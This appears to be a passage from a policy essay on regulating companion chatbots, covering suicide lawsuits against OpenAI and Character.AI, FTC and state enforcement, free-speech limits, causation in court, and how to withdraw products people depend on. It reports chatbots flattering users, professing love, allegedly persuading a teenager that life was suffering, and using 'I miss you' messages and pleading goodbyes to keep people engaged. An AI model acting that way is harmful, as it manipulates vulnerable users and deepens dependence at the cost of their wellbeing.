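The largest group of cases now concerns ChatGPT. Frances and Pierre (2026) count at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. Seven of the ten had died by suicide. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge brought 13 cases against OpenAI together to deal with shared evidence and legal issues, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports, but each family still has to prove its own case. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

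At least one suit will run separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. In April 2026 the judge refused to pause that case while a state court considers the mother's death, according to Daily Journal (2026). The courts could therefore reach different conclusions about his use of ChatGPT.

The case of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide in October 2025 at 40, is one of the closest to emotional dependence. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports that his mother blames ChatGPT's sycophancy, its humanlike features and a memory that deepened his intimacy with it. In February 2024 Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, it replied, "I love you too." This fits his mother's argument that the newer design encouraged a closer bond.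 But by then Gordon had been confiding in ChatGPT for much longer, so the change of model may not be the whole explanation.

Other cases are less about dependence. The father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT convinced his son, over about three months, that life was suffering. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. His complaint is mainly about ideas, so a free-speech defence may be stronger against it. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed two more suits on behalf of people who say ChatGPT contributed to psychosis. One of them, Mariah Hill, had longed to communicate with a dead loved one. Her case suggests that bereaved people may bring this wish to a general assistant as well as to a grief chatbot.

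In early December 2026, according to KQED, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could contain much of the information that outside researchers lack, but the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

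The FTC has since opened a wider investigation into the risks of AI to consumers. The subpoenas reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* are part of that investigation, not the companion inquiry. In January 2025, three organisations also filed a complaint with the agency about Replika. They alleged fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, so this one reflects the campaigners' views, not the agency's findings.

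Kentucky's enforcement action against Character.AI rests mainly on general consumer-protection law. No authority appears to have enforced a statute written for companion chatbots. New York's stricter law, S9051B, cannot be enforced until January 2027, and the earlier statutes are only about a year old.

| Law | Who can take the company to court or fine it | What the company may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
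| California's SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| New York's 2025 law | The state attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices | The FTC | Usually no fine for a first violation |
| GDPR | National authorities; individuals can claim compensation | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

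Unlike ordinary product liability, California's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation make small harms worth suing over. A company that failed to show 10,000 teenagers one required reminder each could owe $10 million, but the families would have to prove an injury. Someone like Owen would probably have no claim, because the three-hour reminder protects only minors and SB 243 doesn't forbid the message that kept him up.

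In China, the government enforces the rules. The December 2025 draft let authorities issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. Suspension could threaten a company much more than a fine, but it would also cut off the users who depend on the service.

### Whether limits on a chatbot's words violate free speech

Suppose New York applied S9051B to a chatbot that told a 15-year-old girl, "I think you were right to be angry with her." The company would argue that the state had banned an opinion. Even if the chatbot has no free-speech rights, the company that shapes its replies may have them, and so does the girl who reads those replies.

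American courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech based on its content unless the state can show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this test to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court rejected the psychological studies California relied on because they showed correlations and small effects but did not show that the games caused aggression. New York would have a similar problem, because the main trials of chatbot warmth and sycophancy recruited adults, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no average harm to health.

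Supporters reply that these laws regulate how a product works. This argument is convincing for rules that an inspector could check without interpreting the chatbot's words, such as China's rule that a chatbot must stop when the user asks to leave, or a hypothetical ban on sending unprompted messages to people whose use has dropped. It is much less convincing for S9051B's restrictions on "flattery" and "personal opinions", because someone has to judge what the reply means.

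Courts can treat even rules about data as restrictions on speech. The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on those grounds in 2011. The law stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to learn what each doctor prescribed and tailor their sales pitches to match. A chatbot company could argue that a rule against using engagement records to choose its messages is similar.

Other scholars offer different grounds for regulation. Figueroa wants a firm line between commercial and non-commercial conversation, and would prohibit undisclosed promotion inside an affectionate exchange. This would be easier to defend, because American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, but it would not cover a companion that only begged the user to stay. The law professor Clare Huntington points out that family law already intervenes in relationships to deal with abuse and imbalances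 of power, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*. That is a good reason to take the relationship seriously, but excessive flattery is rarely grounds for a family court to intervene.

Rules against sexual content for minors are the easiest to defend in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, using a less demanding test than it had applied to a law restricting violent video games.

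### How courts have treated addictive social media

The closest precedent for a law on addictive design is California's SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law in place, partly because NetChoice had not shown that feeds in general express a message, since some may only respond to what each user clicks on. But the court blocked a requirement to hide the number of "likes" from minors by default, because that rule singled out particular information. A lower court had already blocked limits on notifications, the feature most like a companion chatbot's "I miss you" message.

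The litigation continues in separate cases that TikTok and Meta have brought against California's attorney general, listed in Batt and Dinçer's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). In these cases, the companies can argue about their own feeds instead of feeds in general. A companion company would have a stronger argument than either, since its product consists largely of words.

Families have had more success with juries. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a suit brought by a 20-year-old woman. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors decided the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, one more than California requires. The jury held Meta 70% responsible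 and YouTube 30%.

Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's total share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. These sums are tiny for either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal and Meta said it was considering its options. A separate New Mexico trial cost Meta $375 million, but that case centred on child safety and sexual exploitation, so it is weaker evidence about addictive design.

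The Los Angeles verdict shows that jurors will blame a design for one person's compulsive use, even though no diagnosis of social media addiction exists. It leaves the constitutional question to appeals courts. Courts also limit who can sue. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A school that sues over the counsellors it hires for pupils attached to chatbots might lose for the same reason.

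### Proving that a design caused dependence

Experiments measure average effects, but a court has to decide what happened to one person. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 272 in every 1,000 people in the companion-like group fitted the dependency profile, and about 180 would have fitted it anyway. The chatbot's warmth and the emotional topics therefore account for about 92 of the 272, or one in three. In an American civil court, a claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. On these figures alone, someone with the profile would lose, because the odds are about two to one that they would have fitted it without the warmth and the emotional topics.

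Some courts therefore look for evidence that a product at least doubled the risk. Evidence about the individual can make up for weaker statistics. Owen would have a much stronger case if his records showed that he used to stop chatting at eleven and began staying up until two in the week the company introduced cliffhanger goodbyes. His case would be stronger still if other users also began staying up later that week.

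In court, companies point to other causes of the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. The company responded that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. Both figures could be right, and a person already at risk can still be harmed by a product that responds badly.

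The same dispute can be very painful for families. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, before the next social-media trials in California, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Jurors need to know about other possible causes of the harm, but some families will drop a good case to avoid questions about their home lives.

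Proof also depends on who holds the records. A family with access to an account can often recover the conversations, and Gordon's mother drew on years of them for a 59-page complaint. But the conversations don't show which experimental version of the product he was using, what the company was trying to increase, or whether its staff had noticed a problem. Families can demand the company's internal records only after suing, and the company may already have deleted them. Requiring companies to keep records of engagement tests would therefore help in court as well as in audits.

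### Small apps, foreign apps and models at home

The cases so far involve companies that are easy to find. A small companion app based abroad, with no American assets and a new name every year, can ignore a $15,000 daily penalty. Regulators would do better to go through Apple, Google and the payment companies, because small apps need them and they have too much to lose by ignoring the law. Removal from the app stores would make the product harder to find and pay for, though people could still use a website.

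A rule can reduce harm even if some users evade it. If a fifth of users moved to a foreign app that was twice as harmful, the formula for drug restrictions would give 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and any result below one means the restriction reduces harm. The restriction would increase harm if more than half of users moved to such an app. This is one more reason to restrict particular tactics rather than ban companion chatbots outright, since few people would look for an illegal app because their usual one had stopped pleading with them to stay.

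Models that people run on their own computers are harder to control. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and write a persona for it, and nobody else will have a log of the conversations or be able to add a reminder. With some skill, they could also make the model warmer with a steering vector, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. A determined 16-year-old could avoid every rule on companion chatbots this way.

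But nobody profits when that model keeps him talking. It has no advertisements or subscription, and no engineers are comparing its goodbye messages, so the remaining risk comes from the model's warm tone and what the user asks for. Few people are probably willing to set up such a system, either. A regulator could reasonably leave home users alone and concentrate on businesses that sell ready-made companions built on open models.

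### Monitoring chatbots after release

An American drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning about it. For chatbots, a reportable incident might be a user's death, hospital admission or suicide attempt, if the user had recently been talking to the chatbot about it. Companies would often learn of these only from families or the press, so doctors, coroners and relatives should be able to report them too.

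Reports alone would not show that a chatbot was dangerous. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, an app with ten million American users would have about 1,400 suicides among them each year even if it had no effect, and more if it attracted people who were already unhappy. The reports would be useful for their details. If twenty of them described the same failure, such as a chatbot that stopped offering crisis numbers in very long conversations, the company could fix it without waiting for proof that the chatbot had increased the total number of suicides.

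Researchers also need access to usage records and the results of the company's own experiments. The company should not send them intimate conversations. Researchers could write the analysis, have it run on the company's computers and receive only the totals. EU law gives approved researchers a right to some data from very large online platforms and search engines, but most companion apps are too small or fall outside those categories.

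The third requirement is a shared measure of dependence. OpenAI chose its own definition of heightened attachment to estimate how common it was among its users. If Replika counted every user who called the chatbot a partner, it would report a far higher figure, and nobody could tell which product was worse. All large companies should ask a random sample of users the same few questions about distress without the chatbot, lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down.

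They could also learn from outages. A day-long outage affects users regardless of their mood, so it is a rough version of the randomised pause that no researcher has yet tried. A company could survey its users the next morning to find out how many were merely annoyed, like Ruth, and how many had not slept.

No law in force appears to require companies to measure dependence on a common scale. The proposed EU KIDS Act would make larger providers monitor risks to minors. China's draft rules required services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to undergo a security assessment that covered, among other things, how long people used the service.

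California comes closest to regular public reporting. From July 2027, operators covered by SB 243 must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The count will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the company became better at detecting distress. The state could make the count more useful by also asking how many people used the product and how many emergencies the company later learned it had missed.

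## Changing or withdrawing a product that people depend on

If monitoring shows that a companion chatbot is making some people dependent, and a regulator with the recall power that Bernstein proposes orders the company to withdraw it, the people it has harmed most will probably find it hardest to lose. Owen lost sleep and missed a day's work over one weekend's outage, and a recall would be permanent. A company could even cite its users' dependence as a reason against changing or withdrawing the product.

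Companies have already changed or closed companions many times, mostly for their own reasons, and researchers have studied how users reacted.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Italy's order against Replika in February 2023 was partly about children seeing sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt back began replying "let's change the subject".

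De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
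| Share mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

The researchers found no similar swing in the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the reaction. Some of it was serious, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. But many people were angry as customers, and 321 posts after the change mentioned refunds, while only 63 mentioned mental health problems. Users who were indifferent or relieved had little reason to post, so the figures don't show what share of users suffered.

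On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version. The Reddit data end before then, so the researchers tested the effect of this option with an imagined update. They asked 320 users of companion apps to rate how much they would mourn their companion, from 0 to 100. Some read that the update had made their companion cold and rejecting, and others read that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version.

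| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

A cold companion raised mourning by about 42 points without the option and 23 points with it, a reduction of nearly half. But these are predictions about an imaginary event, and a regulator that recalls a dangerous feature can hardly let everyone have it back. Replika's compromise is still a useful model. The company restored the feature only to existing users, which avoided breaking existing relationships and stopped new ones from forming around it. The restriction mainly affected people who had not yet started using the feature, much as the triplicate forms for OxyContin mainly affected people who had not yet started taking the drug.

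### Soulmate, Character.AI's teenagers and GPT-4o

Users of Soulmate learned that the app was in trouble only a few days before it closed in 2023, according to Scientific American. That gave some of them time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Most described the closure as a complicated loss, often as a death, and tried to recreate the companion on another platform. The study did not measure how they had felt before or whether they recovered, so it cannot distinguish brief distress from lasting harm.

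Character.AI gave its teenage users more notice. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by late November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and said it would lower the limit as the date approached. No other company seems to have come closer to withdrawing a companion gradually. The Kentucky Attorney General objects that teenagers kept other features, such as Stories, but keeping part of the product may have softened the loss. Later research found that some users were highly distressed. No one appears to have published figures on whether the gradual limit helped, or whether the teenagers slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to another app.

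OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. In August 2025 it removed the model on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it to paying users within days. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. Some people had built their work around it, others saw it as an irreplaceable companion, and both groups resented having no choice. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues have also studied the GPT-5 launch, and that some users experience such updates as the loss of a relationship.

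GPT-4o is also the model that Austin Gordon's mother and others blame in their lawsuits against OpenAI. People may grieve most for the version that a regulator has the best reason to withdraw, so grief alone doesn't show that withdrawing it was a mistake.

### Thirty disruptions compared

The widest comparison is *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company changed or withdrew a companion. Do, Yuan and colleagues rated each for four risks: how far it interrupted the relationship, how vulnerable the users were, how poorly the company communicated, and how little help it offered with the transition. For 19 of them, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider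 changes in mood.

Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these reactions were worse when the change interrupted the relationship more or the company gave users little help. This is useful to a regulator because it is possible to rate all four risks before a change takes effect.

However, the researchers included a change only if they could document that users had disliked it, except where users lost their companion altogether. The results therefore provide little evidence about changes that users accepted quietly. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people recovered, or whether some were eventually better off. Companies that help their users may differ in other ways from those that don't, so better support may not have caused the milder reactions.

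### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy put millions of users at risk of losing their companions at once. When it filed on 12 October 2026, the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running. It linked to support resources and reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts. It also said it intended to tell subscribers in advance about changes to paid features, but very few users subscribed.

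To keep the platform running, Character.AI had to sell it, and the buyer would need the users' accounts and chats. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. According to Harrison Dupré, Character.AI revealed under pressure from the court that the money came from Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

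In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction. They argued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The buyer could also sell the chats on, although the policy had said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The data included the risk scores that Character.AI had given users it flagged. If a law requires companies to detect crises or dependence, the resulting records could be among the most sensitive things a failed company owns.

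Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International reports that $24.7 million of this is cash (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that chats would move with the platform so that people could carry on using it, and that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to Smirks and Pangs. As of 5 December, both sales still needed court approval. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

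Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands but may not cover every child. The transferred data could still include chats from a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20, or chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, adds that deleting chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them, and cites earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data.

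Destroying Character.AI's models would protect privacy best, but it would also change or end every companion that runs on them. A court could reduce this conflict by letting each adult choose whether to move to the new owner, take a copy and leave, or have everything deleted. People like Ruth could then keep their companions without forcing anyone else to share private information with a company they had never heard of.

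### How doctors stop opioids and benzodiazepines

Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for decades when taking patients off drugs they depend on. In 2019 the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly, or cutting the dose too quickly, had caused severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, distress and suicide in physically dependent patients. It advised doctors to reduce the dose by no more than 10% to 25% every two to four weeks. In 2020 the FDA required a boxed warning on benzodiazepines that sudden withdrawal can cause life-threatening seizures. American guidelines published in 2025 suggest starting with benzodiazepine cuts of 5% to 10% every two to four weeks, and pausing or slowing the reductions if the patient struggles.

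Even a gradual reduction can be risky. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied 113,618 Americans on stable, high doses of opioids. After a reduction began, patients had 7.6 mental health crises per 100 person-years, compared with 3.3 among patients whose doses had not fallen. Doctors may have been reducing doses for patients who were already struggling, so the reduction may not explain the whole gap. But faster reductions were associated with more crises, which supports the advice to reduce doses slowly. The findings also suggest that doctors should not impose a reduction on a patient who is doing well.

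Withdrawing a chatbot resembles reducing someone's supply of a drug mainly in that the person needs more attention once the decision is made, although losing a chatbot does not cause seizures.

### What tapering could mean for a chatbot

The simplest form of tapering is to give people notice. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end. The most attached people benefited most. This is encouraging, but preparing people for one interaction to end is very different from preparing them to lose a companion they have had for three years.

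Gradual time limits are the closest match to a medical taper. Suppose Owen talks to his companion for five hours a day. If the company cut his allowance by a quarter every two weeks, he would reach half an hour a day after 16 weeks. Character.AI gave its teenage users less than four weeks. Nobody knows which pace is better, and a limit may make users value their remaining time more. Character.AI's first limit of two hours a day would not have affected the typical user, since average daily use was well below that.

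A company could also make the companion gradually less warm, but this looks like the worst option. In De Freitas and colleagues' scenario, people mourned because the companion had turned cold, which felt like rejection. Gradual cooling could even strengthen the bond at first, because attachment peaks at moderate warmth.

Exporting chats lets people keep a record, and users objected when Chai tried showing only the latest 14 days of their history. They can also use an export to rebuild the companion on another app, as Soulmate's users tried to do. That may be harmless if the first company has gone out of business, but if a regulator has withdrawn the product as dangerous, the user may end up with the same problem on a less careful app. No study seems to have examined whether an export eases the loss or prolongs it.

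Referral to human support is the most obvious help and perhaps the hardest to provide. A link to a crisis line is useful in an emergency, but someone who has lost their only confidant may need a weekly phone call or a local group. Cagiltay and colleagues studied families after the sudden shutdown of Moxie, a companion robot, and recommended that companies plan for emotional closure as well as the technical side of a shutdown. Nobody appears to have tested such a programme against an ordinary shutdown.

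A company that already has to withdraw a companion chatbot could run the missing trial by randomly assigning groups of users to lose access in different weeks, some through a gradual limit and others on a fixed date. It could then ask everyone about their sleep, mood and contact with friends. The trial would not take the product from anyone who could have kept it, because all users would lose access in the end.

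### Ending a grief chatbot

A widow who loses a simulation of her husband may feel that he has died again. Lindemann expected that a sudden end could set mourners back, although no study has followed people through the closure of a grief chatbot. If she uploaded the only copies of his voice messages, the closure could also destroy them, so the company should return the original recordings and letters before anything else.

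Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, researchers at Cambridge, proposed in 2024 that companies develop dignified ways of retiring grief chatbots, such as a digital funeral. They also described a hypothetical father who secretly buys a 20-year contract for a simulation of himself, which his children can't switch off after he dies. Companies should therefore offer a planned ending to relatives who want one, as well as to those whose chatbot is being withdrawn.

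Project December gave each simulation a limited amount of conversation, after which it ended. Joshua Barbeau, who used it to imitate his dead fiancée, kept some in reserve so that he would not have to watch the simulation end. His choice suggests that a countdown can make the last session feel like a second death. A kinder design would set the end date in advance, let the mourner decide whether to have a final conversation, and prevent the simulation from pleading to stay. Some people may want it to say goodbye in the dead person's voice, while others would find that unbearable.

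Participants in Manning and colleagues' study were most afraid of contact that never ended, so some mourners may welcome a planned ending. A company can arrange one most easily at the start, by selling three sessions instead of a subscription.

### What a recall order should contain

A regulator should first decide whether the fault can be removed without disturbing the companion. A cliffhanger at bedtime, or an "I miss you" sent to people whose use has dropped, can go overnight, because the relationship survives without it. A chatbot that encourages suicide also has to stop at once, whatever the effect on its users. A slower process makes sense when the harm builds up gradually and the remedy would end the companion or change its character. In that case, the order should include the following:

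- **New users:** The company stops accepting them immediately, so that nobody else becomes attached during the notice period.
- **Notice:** Existing users get a fixed date and a plain explanation. Sixty days would be a reasonable starting point, though no study supports a particular length.
- **Sales:** The company may not use the coming loss to sell upgrades or extra time, and it refunds unused subscriptions.
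- **Data:** Users can download or delete their chats, and no chats or risk scores pass to a new owner without the user's consent.
- **Support:** The company offers a staffed helpline and contacts the heaviest users directly, since the people who most need help may not look for it.
- **Measurement:** The company withdraws access in random stages where this is safe, and an independent researcher follows users for at least six months.

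A bankrupt company may also be unable to pay for this. At Character.AI's 2026 rate, 60 days of computing would have cost about $14 million. A regulator could require large companion chatbot companies to set aside money for closure while they are still solvent, as some governments already require of mining companies.
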